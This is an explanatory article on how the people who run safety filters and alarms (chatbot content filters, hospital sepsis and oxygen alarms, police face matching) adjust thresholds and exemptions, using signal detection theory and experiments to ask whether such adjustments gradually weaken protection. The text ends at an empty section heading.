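# How users change the safety filters of deployed AI systems, and whether they weaken them over time

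## What a safety filter is and how its users can change it

A safety filter, or detector, is a component of an AI system that scores an input, an output or a situation for possible harm, and blocks it, flags it or raises an alert when the score is high enough. Chatbots have filters for dangerous or hateful text. Hospitals use detectors that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and police forces use software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Simpler devices, such as bedside oxygen alarms, work the same way and provide some of the most careful evidence. Many of these filters have controls that let the people who run or use the system make them stricter or laxer, or silence them. Whether those people gradually weaken the filters is disputed.

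The provider builds the system, the deployer runs it for some purpose, and the end user works with it. For one widely used sepsis detector, the provider is Epic, which builds the model into electronic medical records, the deployer is a hospital, and the end user is the clinician who gets the alert. Here, "user" by itself covers both the hospital and the clinician, but not the patient, who suffers if an infection is missed and has no say in the settings.

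### From a score to an action

*Safety and content filters*, Google's documentation for its Gemini models, gives an example of a chat filter blocking a reply. The filter scores the probability that the reply contains dangerous content at 0.95 out of 1, and hate speech at 0.11. It places the 0.95 in the highest of four bands and blocks the reply. The loosest blocking setting would allow a reply in the medium band, but the next stricter setting would block it. The score at which a filter acts is called its threshold.

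Scoring content and deciding what to do with the score are separate steps, often done by different parties. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers a moderation service that returns scores and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. *FlexGuard* (2026), which presents a research filter that scores content from 0 to 100, suggests thresholds of 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A score may measure how likely content is to be harmful but not how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second sentence worse. A developer who allows low-scoring content may therefore allow some severe content too.

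Every case then ends in one of four ways. The filter acts on something harmful (a hit), lets something harmful through (a miss), acts on something harmless (a false alarm), or lets something harmless through (a correct pass). The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches. Users mostly experience the predictive value instead, which is the probability that an alert, or the absence of one, is correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

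*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Epic's sepsis detector across 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. About 33 in every thousand stays involved sepsis. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the detector caught 20 of them and missed 13. It also flagged about 120 of the 967 stays without sepsis, or six false alerts for every true one. When the detector did not alert, the patient did not have sepsis 98.5 percent of the time, compared with the nearly 97 percent of stays in which a detector that never alerted would be right.

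When a harm is rarer, an equally accurate filter raises more false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show indicators of suicide or self-harm, The Decoder reported. If a detector as accurate as the sepsis model screened those users, it would raise roughly 130 false alarms for each correct one. This example is hypothetical and doesn't describe OpenAI's own detectors, but it shows how the same filter can be tolerable in one setting and unbearable in another.

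### Four ways to change a filter

The simplest change is to move the threshold. Anyone with access to the settings can read the threshold and restore it within seconds, but this doesn't undo what the filter let through in the meantime. A filter's strictness can also change while its threshold stays the same, if the model that produces the scores changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

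Users can also add exemptions or standing permissions. For example, they can have the filter skip a category, keep a patient's alerts muted, or let an AI agent run a certain command from now on without an approval prompt (a request that a person confirm the action first). Exemptions are harder to see than threshold changes because the main threshold stays the same. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filtering platform on which each request can carry its own list of categories and sensitivity setting. This is convenient for a company with many products, but an auditor would have to go through the request logs to learn how strict the filter had been. Deleting an exemption is easy if someone remembers why it was added.

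Small exemptions can also do more damage than they appear to. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts temporarily. Tuttle and colleagues modelled an automatic eight-hour mute after each alert. The score for how well the detector ranked patients about to develop sepsis above other patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They think early false alarms triggered mutes that silenced later alerts that would have mattered. Clinicians who mute only the alerts they judge false might do less harm than the automatic mute did.

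Switching the filter off is the easiest change to spot in a settings file and the easiest to reverse, but it can remove the evidence a developer needs to decide whether to reverse it. On Google's enterprise platform, the "off" setting stops the blocking and returns no scores. A separate, restricted setting also stops the blocking but still returns scores, so a developer using it can count what the filter would have caught.

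The most fundamental change is to retrain the filter or rewrite the policy it applies. A conventional classifier infers its policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, not from a written policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. Users can't see what changed by inspecting the model, so they have to test it, and they need a saved copy of the old version to undo the change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an alternative, a model that reads the developer's written policy together with the content and judges the content against it. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for filters of this type, describes their appeal as letting an organisation adapt the filter by editing text. The organisation can easily compare two versions of the text and restore the old one, but it still needs tests to find out how changing one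 sentence affects the filter's decisions across a million messages.

Any of these controls can also tighten a filter. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered ready-made policies that developers can load to give teenagers more protection.

### Loosening, weakening and drift

A loosening is any change after which a safeguard stops fewer of the harms it is meant to stop. A weakening is a loosening that is expected to leave people worse off overall, counting everyone affected. If a loosening is expected to leave them better off, it corrects a setting that was too strict. Drift is a gradual change in one direction through many small adjustments, none of them intended as a decision to give up protection. Drift doesn't always weaken a filter, and a single deliberate decision can also weaken one.

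In a neonatal intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, an alarm sounded whenever a baby's blood oxygen left the range from 90 to 95 percent. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, counted 14 alarms per patient-hour that stopped by themselves. Of the 131 such alarms they watched, three required action. Over five rounds of changes, the team widened the alarm range to 86 to 97 percent, lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 10 to 20 seconds, and tried a new sensor. The self-stopping alarms fell to 5 per patient-hour, and the babies still spent half their time in the target range.

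This was probably a loosening, since a brief dip to 87 percent no longer sets off an alarm and three in 131 alarms had been useful. But everything the team measured suggests it was a correction. Time in range is only an average, and 30 patient-days per round would be unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. Still, because the team chose a measure of harm in advance and checked it after every round, the series of small changes, nearly all towards fewer alarms, was not drift.

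*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes how another intensive care unit changed its default alarm settings. In 2014, the unit silenced the audible alarm for one type of irregular heartbeat. In 2016, it lowered its oxygen limit from 90 to 88 percent and lengthened a delay. The unit made these changes deliberately to reduce alarms, but an outsider who saw only the dates and numbers could not tell whether they were deliberate or the result of drift.

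A developer might build a tool for novelists and switch off the filter for dangerous content because it keeps blocking murder scenes. This loosening is not drift, because the developer made it deliberately and in one step. Whether it is a weakening depends on how many of the blocked passages were fiction, how much real harm the filter was preventing, and whether the readers include children. If the developer misjudged these, the change was a weakening from the start.

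In the third case, a team adds one exemption a week for a year, each in response to a false alarm. If each exemption removes 1 percent of the remaining alerts, about 40 percent are gone after 52 weeks, though no single week's change looks like a decision about safety. This is drift if the filter now stops fewer harms, but it may be harmless on balance if nearly all the lost alerts were false. However, nobody has checked the exemptions together, and one that was sound in week 3 may cover something quite different by week 50.

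### When a higher threshold protects people

Raising the threshold of a chat filter weakens it, because the filter then needs more evidence before it acts and lets more harmful content through. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that in face matching, a higher threshold produces fewer false matches of innocent passers-by but misses more of the people on the watchlist. The force runs its system at 55. Its scientific adviser said that lowering the threshold to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7 percent and the proportion of false alarms by 0.23 percent, which he thought was not necessarily worth it.

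Users may lower a threshold where a chat developer would raise it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of the national custody-photo database in 2024, after tests showed more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about lost leads, and the police chiefs' council reversed the change the next month. Lowering the threshold removed a protection for the people in the photos, but it may have restored one for victims whose attackers are in the database.

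A low-oxygen alarm sounds when a reading falls below its limit, so a smaller number means fewer alarms. "Stricter" and "looser" are safer terms, as long as the description also says for whom.

### The case for each side

People who expect users to weaken filters over time point out that a false alarm interrupts someone's work immediately, while a miss often goes unnoticed and may harm someone else weeks later. Meyer and Sheridan (2017) argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users respond strongly to false alarms and have difficulty collecting the information they need to choose a good setting. Experiments support the second claim. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010) reports that participants who knew both the chance of a fault and the payoffs still set their thresholds wrongly, and came closest when they also had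 the predictive values. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, review an earlier experiment in which people moved the threshold the wrong way about 30 percent of the time.

These experiments show more clearly that people adjust settings poorly than that they loosen them over time, because a wrong setting is not necessarily too loose. Staff opinion is also inconclusive. In *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration*, a survey of 1,019 neonatal intensive care staff, 23 percent agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately. At the Mayo Clinic, 84 percent agreed with a similar statement that also mentioned ignoring alarms.

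Others argue that users know their setting best and that defaults are often poor. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) followed 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital and found that half of all oxygen readings fell outside the default limits, mostly above the upper one. The study protocol recommended disabling the upper limit for babies who were not on extra oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently. They had good reason to loosen this setting and still left it in place, which is evidence against the idea that annoyance always leads users to loosen alarms. Adjusting the limits can also work well. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, cites a study in which a 15 percent change to heart-rate and breathing limits cut non-actionable alarms by 43 percent without compromising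 patient safety.

An over-sensitive filter can lead to deaths if people learn to ignore it. No single threshold suits everyone. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct texts with a simulated spell-checker and found that the better threshold depended on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. For abler users on easier passages, the more sensitive setting cut errors by 30 percent. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that worked better for them. This supports local adjustment but gives little reason to think that users will find the right setting by choosing the one they prefer.

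## Setting a threshold and telling a correction from a weakening

Users often prefer a setting that doesn't suit them, so their preference can't show whether loosening a filter was a correction. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of sorting cases into two categories on imperfect evidence, provides a standard that doesn't depend on user preference. It gives the threshold with the lowest expected loss, once someone has stated how well the filter separates harmful cases from harmless ones, how common harmful cases are, and how bad each kind of error is.

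### Where the best threshold lies

Suppose a filter scores many harmless requests, and the scores form a bell curve (a normal distribution) around their average. Harmful requests form a second bell curve with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of 0, the scores don't help tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and at 4 the curves barely overlap. In between, some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so every threshold produces errors. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that do.

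The best threshold is the score at which blocking requests and letting them through produce equal losses. For requests with a given score, the loss from letting them through is the number of harmful ones times the loss from each miss, and the loss from blocking them is the number of harmless ones times the loss from each false alarm. Blocking produces the larger loss at low scores and the smaller loss at high scores. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, which compares animals' choices with the ideal, locates the same point geometrically, as the place where the two bell curves cross after scaling each by how often its category occurs and how often a correct response to it earns a reward.

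The likelihood ratio of a score is the height of the harmful bell at that score divided by the height of the harmless bell, before any scaling. A score with a ratio of 2 turns up twice as often among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The rule for the best threshold is then:

optimal ratio = (1 − base rate) / base rate × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The filter should act on every score whose ratio is above the optimal ratio. The optimal ratio is higher, and the filter should therefore be looser, when the harm is rarer. It is lower when missing a case would do more damage.

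This version gives correct outcomes a value of zero. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a paper on decisions by tinnitus patients, uses a fuller version that adds the benefit of a correct pass to the cost of a false alarm, and the benefit of a hit to the cost of a miss. The two versions give the same answer if each cost in the shorter one is the whole difference between getting a case right and getting it wrong.

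Suppose a chat filter has a d′ of 2, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The optimal threshold is the score where the likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless equals 999 × 1/500, or about 2. If harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the ratio at a score x is e^(2x − 2), which reaches 2 when x is about 1.35. A threshold there flags about 74 percent of harmful requests and 8.9 percent of harmless ones.

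In every 1,000 requests, this filter wrongly blocks about 89 and has a 74 percent chance of catching the harmful one, which works out to about 120 false alarms for each true one. The expected loss is 89 from false alarms plus 128 from the 26 percent chance of a miss, or 217 in total, and no other threshold for this filter gives a lower total. Most people who worked with it would still conclude that it was broken. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that because danger is usually so rare, most warnings can be false even when a very sensitive detector is set to warn only on very strong evidence, and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all.

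Real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width. When they don't, someone has to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold from labelled cases, and the percentages will differ from those above. The method of weighing missed detections against false alarms stays the same.

### The user's best setting and everyone's

Now suppose the person who controls the filter bears the full loss from every false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss. The rest falls on people who have no say in the setting. For this user, the loss from a miss is 50, so the optimal ratio is 999/50, or about 20. At that threshold the detection rate is only 31 percent. Per 1,000 requests, the user's own loss falls from about 102 to 41, while the total loss across everyone rises from about 217 to 352.

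The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 requests at several settings of the same filter, from strictest to loosest.

| Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Detection rate | False alarms | User's cost | Everyone's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 256 | 261 | 301 |
| 2 | 74% | 89 | 102 | 217 |
| 5 | 58% | 36 | 57 | 247 |
| 20 | 31% | 6 | 41 | 352 |
| Filter off | 0% | 0 | 50 | 500 |

A user who starts at 0.5 and loosens the filter step by step gains from every step up to 20. The combined loss to everyone, including the user, falls until 2 and then rises, but the user can't tell this from their own losses, which keep falling. A series of reasonable corrections can therefore turn into a weakening even though the size of the steps and the reasons for them stay the same.

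This user's loss is 50 with the filter off and 102 at the setting that is best for everyone. Offered only those two choices, the user will switch the filter off, and everyone's loss will rise to 500. A slider that the user moves to 20 gives a bad result, but a better one than switching the filter off. A better detector would help more. With a d′ of 3, the user's loss at the best setting for everyone is about 47, so even this user would rather keep the filter on. But users who can move the threshold can seldom improve the separation, which depends on the underlying model.

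A user who bears only part of the costs will still choose the setting that is best for everyone if their share is the same for misses and false alarms, such as a tenth of each. Unequal shares can also lead to too much protection. A company might fear headlines about harmful replies and hardly notice the customers its filter wrongly refuses. If it bears the full cost of misses but a tenth of the cost of false alarms, it will prefer a ratio of about 0.2 and block 42 percent of harmless requests. Everyone's cost is then about 440, which is higher than under the user who wanted too little protection.

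A loosening is a weakening if the extra misses it is expected to cause would do more harm, counting everyone affected, than the false alarms it is expected to avoid. Otherwise, it is a correction or makes no difference. Going from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 20 avoids about 83 false alarms per 1,000 requests and adds about 0.43 misses, or about 191 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The change is therefore a weakening if a miss does more harm than 191 false alarms, and a correction if it does less. Because the definition uses expected harm, a weakening is still a weakening even if a year happens to pass without a disaster.

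People will often disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 300 false alarms and someone who thinks it is as bad as 1,000 can still agree that this change is a weakening, because both figures are above the break-even figure of 191. Someone who says 100 will call the same change a correction, and further measurement of the filter can't settle that disagreement. Anyone who calls a change a weakening should therefore say how many false alarms they think are as bad as one miss. The break-even figure is useful because it doesn't depend on whose judgement is right. With it, people can argue about whether a miss is worse than 191 false alarms, which is a narrower question than whether the filter is too strict, and one that people who would suffer from a miss can answer too.

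A threshold also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If the scores of Epic's sepsis detector in the Boston evaluation followed two bell curves of equal width, d′ would be about 1.4, and the recommended threshold would be best for someone who thinks missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a false alert. A hospital can then debate that ratio. It may find it far too low, or about right because staff also have other ways of noticing sepsis.

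A dispute about the base rate is different because evidence can settle it. In a writing tool where nearly every alarming passage is fiction, perhaps only one request in 10,000 is harmful. The optimal ratio for everyone is then 9,999/500, or about 20. That same setting was a weakening when one request in 1,000 was harmful, so an auditor who compares two deployments by their thresholds alone can't tell which is under-protected.

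Whether a change counts as a correction or a weakening also depends on the starting point. Going from 0.5 to 5 lowers everyone's cost from 301 to 247, so the whole change is a correction, even though the last part, from 2 to 5, is a weakening. Reviewers who compare only this year's setting with the original one would approve the change and miss the chance to lower the cost to 217.

All these calculations assume that the filter blocks the request. When it only alerts a person, the errors that count are the ones left after the person has responded, and an alarm that goes off more often can leave more of them. Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, paid people in a driving simulator for safe decisions about overtaking. One warning threshold, the best for a machine deciding alone,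 produced no misses but frequent false alarms. Another, calculated for the machine and driver as a team, produced some misses and no false alarms. The drivers did best with the second. With the first, four of the ten drivers occasionally ignored the warning and made risky attempts to pass, possibly because of the earlier false alarms. If drivers took fewer risks with the second threshold, switching to it didn't weaken the protection, because the warning and the driver together stopped more harm.

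### Whether people can find the right setting

Assaf Botzer, Joachim Meyer and two colleagues tested this in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line. A signal turned red or green for each product, and the student decided whether to make or discard it. The students chose the threshold for the red signal and could reset it after every 10 products in a batch of 40. Either 15 or 85 percent of the products in a batch were faulty. Students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. They all knew the fault rate and the penalties. For each threshold they considered, a third of them also saw the predictive values, and another third also saw the detection and false-alarm rates.

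The experiment measured thresholds as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean fewer alarms. When the fault rate switched between its two levels, the best threshold moved by about 3.5, and the students moved theirs by 1.9 on average. When the penalties were swapped, the best threshold moved by about 1.7, and the students moved theirs by less than 0.5. Students who saw predictive values adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate, moving their thresholds by about 3.6, but moved them by only about 0.2 for the penalties. They lost the fewest points, 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 for the group that saw detection and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for the group that saw neither. Only the difference between the best and worst groups was statistically reliable.

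Over the first three blocks of ten products, practice brought the students' settings closer to the patterns that the mathematical models predict. The settings then levelled off, while the time spent on each one fell from about 17 seconds to 10. After every product, the screen showed the students whether they had been right and how many points they had lost. Few deployed filters can give that feedback for a miss. Even with it, experience didn't bring the students any closer to giving the costs their proper weight.

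The second experiment, with 57 students, separated the two influences more cleanly. Botzer and colleagues began with a fault rate of 30 percent and costly false alarms, then changed either the fault rate or the costs. They chose the numbers so that both changes called for the same new threshold, about 2.6 lower. Students given predictive values moved their thresholds by 2.9 when the fault rate changed, but by only 0.9 when the costs did. Students given detection and false-alarm rates moved theirs by about 0.9 in both cases. The students with predictive values again had the smallest losses, 7.5 points per product compared with 9.5 and 12.8 in the other groups.

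When the researchers asked the students how they had chosen, many said they aimed for about 95 percent certainty on one kind of outcome and about 85 percent on the other. These targets sound reasonable but are unrelated to the consequences of an error. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95 percent is a standard threshold, so other people may aim for different figures. Aiming for these targets worked tolerably in these experiments because faults were common.

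Showing users the predictive values would work very badly for rare harms. Botzer and colleagues expect that people who insist on a high predictive value would set extremely high thresholds when faults are rarer than one in 1,000, and would catch very few of them. They didn't test this. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the chat filter would need a threshold so high for 80 percent of its alerts to be right that it would catch fewer than 2 in every 1,000 harmful requests. The filter would look excellent to the user because most of its alerts would be right, but everyone would be practically no better off than with the filter off.

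People also tend to err in the other direction. In many experiments, they move their thresholds the right way but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the likelihood ratio. When harm is rare and a miss isn't much worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is very high, and a sluggish user will stop short of it and accept too many alarms. So not every error in these studies is evidence of loosening. It is still unknown which tendency prevails at very low base rates, and this matters because most of the harms that chat filters screen for are rare.

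In an experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), people moved the threshold the wrong way about 30 percent of the time. According to Botzer and colleagues, they still performed nearly as well as participants whose system set the best threshold automatically. The table above suggests that this is because costs change slowly near the best setting. A user of the chat filter who settles on 5 when the best ratio is 2 raises everyone's cost by about 14 percent, and smaller mistakes raise it less. Users don't need to find the exact optimum, but somebody has to stop them from ending up far from it.

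A setting that is well chosen for a whole deployment may still suit some users badly. Gadala and colleagues give the example of collision warnings. Novice drivers overlook more dangers, which is a reason to make the warning more sensitive, but they may also brake abruptly at false alarms, which is a reason to make it less sensitive. We can't tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger. In the spell-checker experiment, weaker users made fewer errors on easy passages with the quieter setting, but abler users did not. On difficult passages, weaker users did better with the sensitive setting, and abler users did about equally well with both.

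These patterns are less certain than the headline figure of 30 percent suggests. The result for easy passages was statistically significant when Gadala and colleagues measured ability by errors in the same editing task, but not when they used a separate dictation test. Their evidence that the best setting depends on the combination of ability and difficulty is stronger, with three of four analyses reaching significance. The study also raises a concern about letting individuals choose their own setting. Among the 35 participants who named a favourite, neither the abler ones nor those with the most to gain were better at picking the setting that helped them.

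The most encouraging result for user control is in *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019). In a simulated computer-security task, some participants had a warning system fixed at a low threshold, which produced many alarms, while others could choose their threshold. Those who could choose tended to pick high thresholds. They trusted the system more, reported a lower workload, obeyed its alarms more often and performed better than those with the fixed system.

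Wiczorek and Zirk call these high thresholds "conservative". They mean that such thresholds raise fewer alarms, since they blame low ones for the many false alarms. Many readers would take the word to mean cautious and therefore quick to raise the alarm. In the title of the driving study by Lehto and colleagues, "conservative" apparently refers to the setting with many alarms, and Botzer and colleagues use it for thresholds that stay close to neutral. In the tinnitus paper, a "strict" criterion is one that demands more evidence, which would make a filter laxer. Anyone collecting findings about "conservative" users has to check each time whether those users wanted more alarms or fewer.

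Participants in the security experiment loosened the filter by raising its threshold, and did better as a result. Judging by their performance, this corrected an over-strict default. However, the comparison group had a fixed low threshold, and a fixed high one might have worked just as well. In that case, the benefit came from the setting rather than the freedom to choose it. Participants who were more willing to take financial risks also chose higher thresholds. That is fine when they are risking their own points, but if a hospital or school let one employee set the threshold, that person's willingness to take risks would determine how much protection other people get.

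### When the system supplies the statistics

According to Meyer and Sheridan, it is difficult to work out the right threshold and to collect the information for it. A provider might hope to remove both obstacles by having the system display the relevant statistics.

Part of the second obstacle does go away, because a deployer who reviews alerts can learn fairly quickly what share of them are right, and the system can do the counting. Misses are much harder to count because they are among the requests the filter let through. At the best setting for everyone, the chat filter passes about 910 of every 1,000 requests, and roughly one in 3,500 of those is harmful. To find ten misses, reviewers would have to read about 35,000 passed requests and judge them all correctly. A provider with many customers could do that and share the result, but a small company or a single hospital ward probably couldn't.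 A pooled figure also hides important local differences. If harmful requests are half as common in one deployment as in the pool, the optimal ratio there is about twice as high.

The students on the production line had about as much help as any display could give. They knew the fault rate and the costs, some could see the predictive values of every setting they considered, and all learned of each error within seconds. Those who saw predictive values responded almost perfectly to the fault rate, but the other groups responded too little, and every group responded far too weakly to costs. Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate thresholds and set them automatically wherever they can, and otherwise expect people to adjust in the right direction but miss the best setting by a wide margin.

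The strong reaction to false alarms that Meyer and Sheridan emphasise hardly appears in these results. In each experiment, the best thresholds for the different conditions average zero. The students' settings in the first experiment averaged about 0.2, a slight preference for fewer alarms that is much smaller than the differences between individuals. In the second, the two groups that saw statistics averaged almost exactly zero. One likely reason is that participants saw misses and false alarms on the same screen, equally soon, and lost points themselves for both. The preference for fewer alarms could be much stronger where misses are discovered late or harm someone else, but these experiments can't show how much stronger.

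Showing users statistics does not close the gap between the setting that is best for the user and the one that is best for everyone. Even if the display is complete, the user reads it perfectly, and false alarms irritate the user no more than their actual harm warrants, a user who bears a tenth of the harm from a miss will still choose a ratio of about 20. The display will only help the user find that ratio sooner and more exactly. To close the gap, the calculation has to include the harm a miss does to other people, and the filter's logs don't contain that figure.

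## Predicting whether users will loosen a filter

A user who bears only a small share of the harm from misses would gain from a looser filter, but that doesn't tell us whether the user will actually loosen it. People who predict gradual loosening rely on four claims:

- False alarms are frequent, and users notice them at once.
- Misses are rare, come to light late or harm somebody else.
- People adjust a setting according to what has happened to them recently.
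- Loosening takes little effort, and users seldom undo it.

If all of these conditions hold, each adjustment is more likely to loosen the filter than to tighten it, and the adjustments accumulate even though nobody wants less protection. The prediction depends on users encountering false alarms and misses in different ways. When Botzer and colleagues showed students both kinds of error on the same screen, the students' settings showed hardly any bias towards fewer alarms.

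### False alarms are frequent and noticed at once

When a harm is rare, most alerts are false even if the filter is good. Surveys of factories provide evidence on what people do when protection gets in their way. A guard that stops a machine whenever its door is open protects workers' hands, but it also stops the machine when a careful worker needs to watch it run, which is equivalent to a false alarm.

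Between 2020 and 2022, the research institute of DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 63 percent named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often bypass safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. In these tasks, someone has to see parts moving. About 45 percent said that workers bypass movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which respondents generally found less of a hindrance. This fits the idea that people bypass safeguards because they get in the way, though some devices may also be harder to bypass than others.

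However, the person who can change the filter may not be the one affected by its false alarms. If a shop's chatbot refuses a harmless question, the customer may leave without complaining, and the shop manager won't find out. A filter that only marks messages for later review doesn't interrupt anyone. People also sometimes put up with a nuisance they could remove, as the Kenyan nurses did when they left the upper oxygen limit in place. The pressure to loosen a filter is therefore strong only where false alarms interrupt someone who can change the setting, or lead to complaints that reach that person.

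### Misses are rare, late or somebody else's

In the late 1970s, few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip therefore rewarded drivers who didn't wear a belt, because they had saved the effort without being harmed, while those who wore one had been inconvenienced for no tangible benefit.

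They also describe an experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. The rarer hazards caused larger losses, so the expected loss was the same for all five. Of the participants, 73 percent insured against a hazard with a 25 percent chance, but only 33 percent insured against one with a 0.2 percent chance, which would have made them lose the farm. People can therefore neglect rare harms even when their own property is at risk. A filter's user often has a further reason to neglect them, because someone else would bear the harm.

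Yet people can also be too afraid of rare events, particularly when they have only read about them. In a classic study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Erev describes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, people chose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20 percent took the gamble, although the expected loss was the same. Slovic and colleagues thought nuclear power was a similar case, because the public had no first-hand experience of its safety and learned about it from news coverage that emphasised breakdowns. A company that has just read about a chatbot disaster may likewise start with a filter that is too strict. The claim that people give rare misses too little weight is therefore more convincing for those who have used a filter for a while than for those setting one up.

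### People go by recent experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared two ways of learning about a risk. They gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

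One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble lost slightly more on average, and 64 percent of those who read the description chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who pressed the buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction they would if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

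The students' small samples explain much of this result. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total before choosing. On average across the problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and many never saw it. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest.

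A later experiment that Erev describes partly answers the objection that the students were just poorly informed, because its participants knew the odds. They chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and from the sixth round they saw the results of both options. The share choosing the gamble rose from 49 percent before any feedback to 65 percent after five rounds of it. Neither choice was a mistake, since the expected losses were equal, but what people had just seen changed their choices even though they already knew the correct probabilities.

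Erev and his colleagues explain the pattern by reliance on small samples. On this account, people choose as if they had called to mind a few past experiences and picked whatever did best in those. If an event has probability p, the chance that k independent experiences contain no instance of it is (1 − p)^k. That chance is greater than one half whenever

k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

The limit is about 13.5 for an event with a probability of 0.05, so most samples of 13 or fewer contain no instance of the event. The limit is about 693 for a probability of 0.001. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical chat filter.

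| Event | Probability per request | Largest sample that will probably contain none |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, at the setting best for everyone | 8.9% | 7 |
| Harmful request getting through, filter off | 0.1% | 692 |
| Miss, at the setting best for everyone | 0.026% | about 2,700 |

Suppose a user thinks back over 50 requests to compare the setting that is best for everyone, at a likelihood ratio of 2, with the looser one at 20. The looser setting would have avoided about four false alarms, and there is a 98 percent chance that it would have caused no extra misses. The user will conclude that the looser setting is better, even if they personally bear all the harm from every miss. Small samples can therefore lead users to weaken the filter even without the conflict of interest that arises when harm is shared unequally.

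The small size of the samples matters less than it may seem, because even a careful person learns almost nothing about harms this rare from their own experience. Someone who perfectly remembered 2,000 requests at the stricter setting would still have a 60 percent chance of never having seen a miss.

The best-known example outside the laboratory involves car radios in Israel in the late 1990s. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) recounts a finding by Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) that most buyers of new cars paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which they could take with them to deter thieves. After only two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. The owners would have borne the loss themselves, and two weeks is too short to learn how often thieves steal radios.

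Two weeks is long enough, though, to learn how tedious it is to carry a panel around, and some owners may have correctly decided that the precaution was more trouble than they had expected. It is similarly unclear whether a user who loosens a filter is correcting a mistake. In the first weeks, users learn a lot about how much of a nuisance the filter is and almost nothing about the danger, so they may judge the nuisance correctly without knowing how much risk they are taking on.

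Behaviour can change quickly even when a safety rule stays the same. Ten drivers using a partly automated car were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Knowing about a danger also does little to prevent risky behaviour. Plonsky and colleagues cite evidence that workers often don't wear protective gear unless supervisors enforce it, even when they overestimate the risk.

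### Where experience makes people more careful

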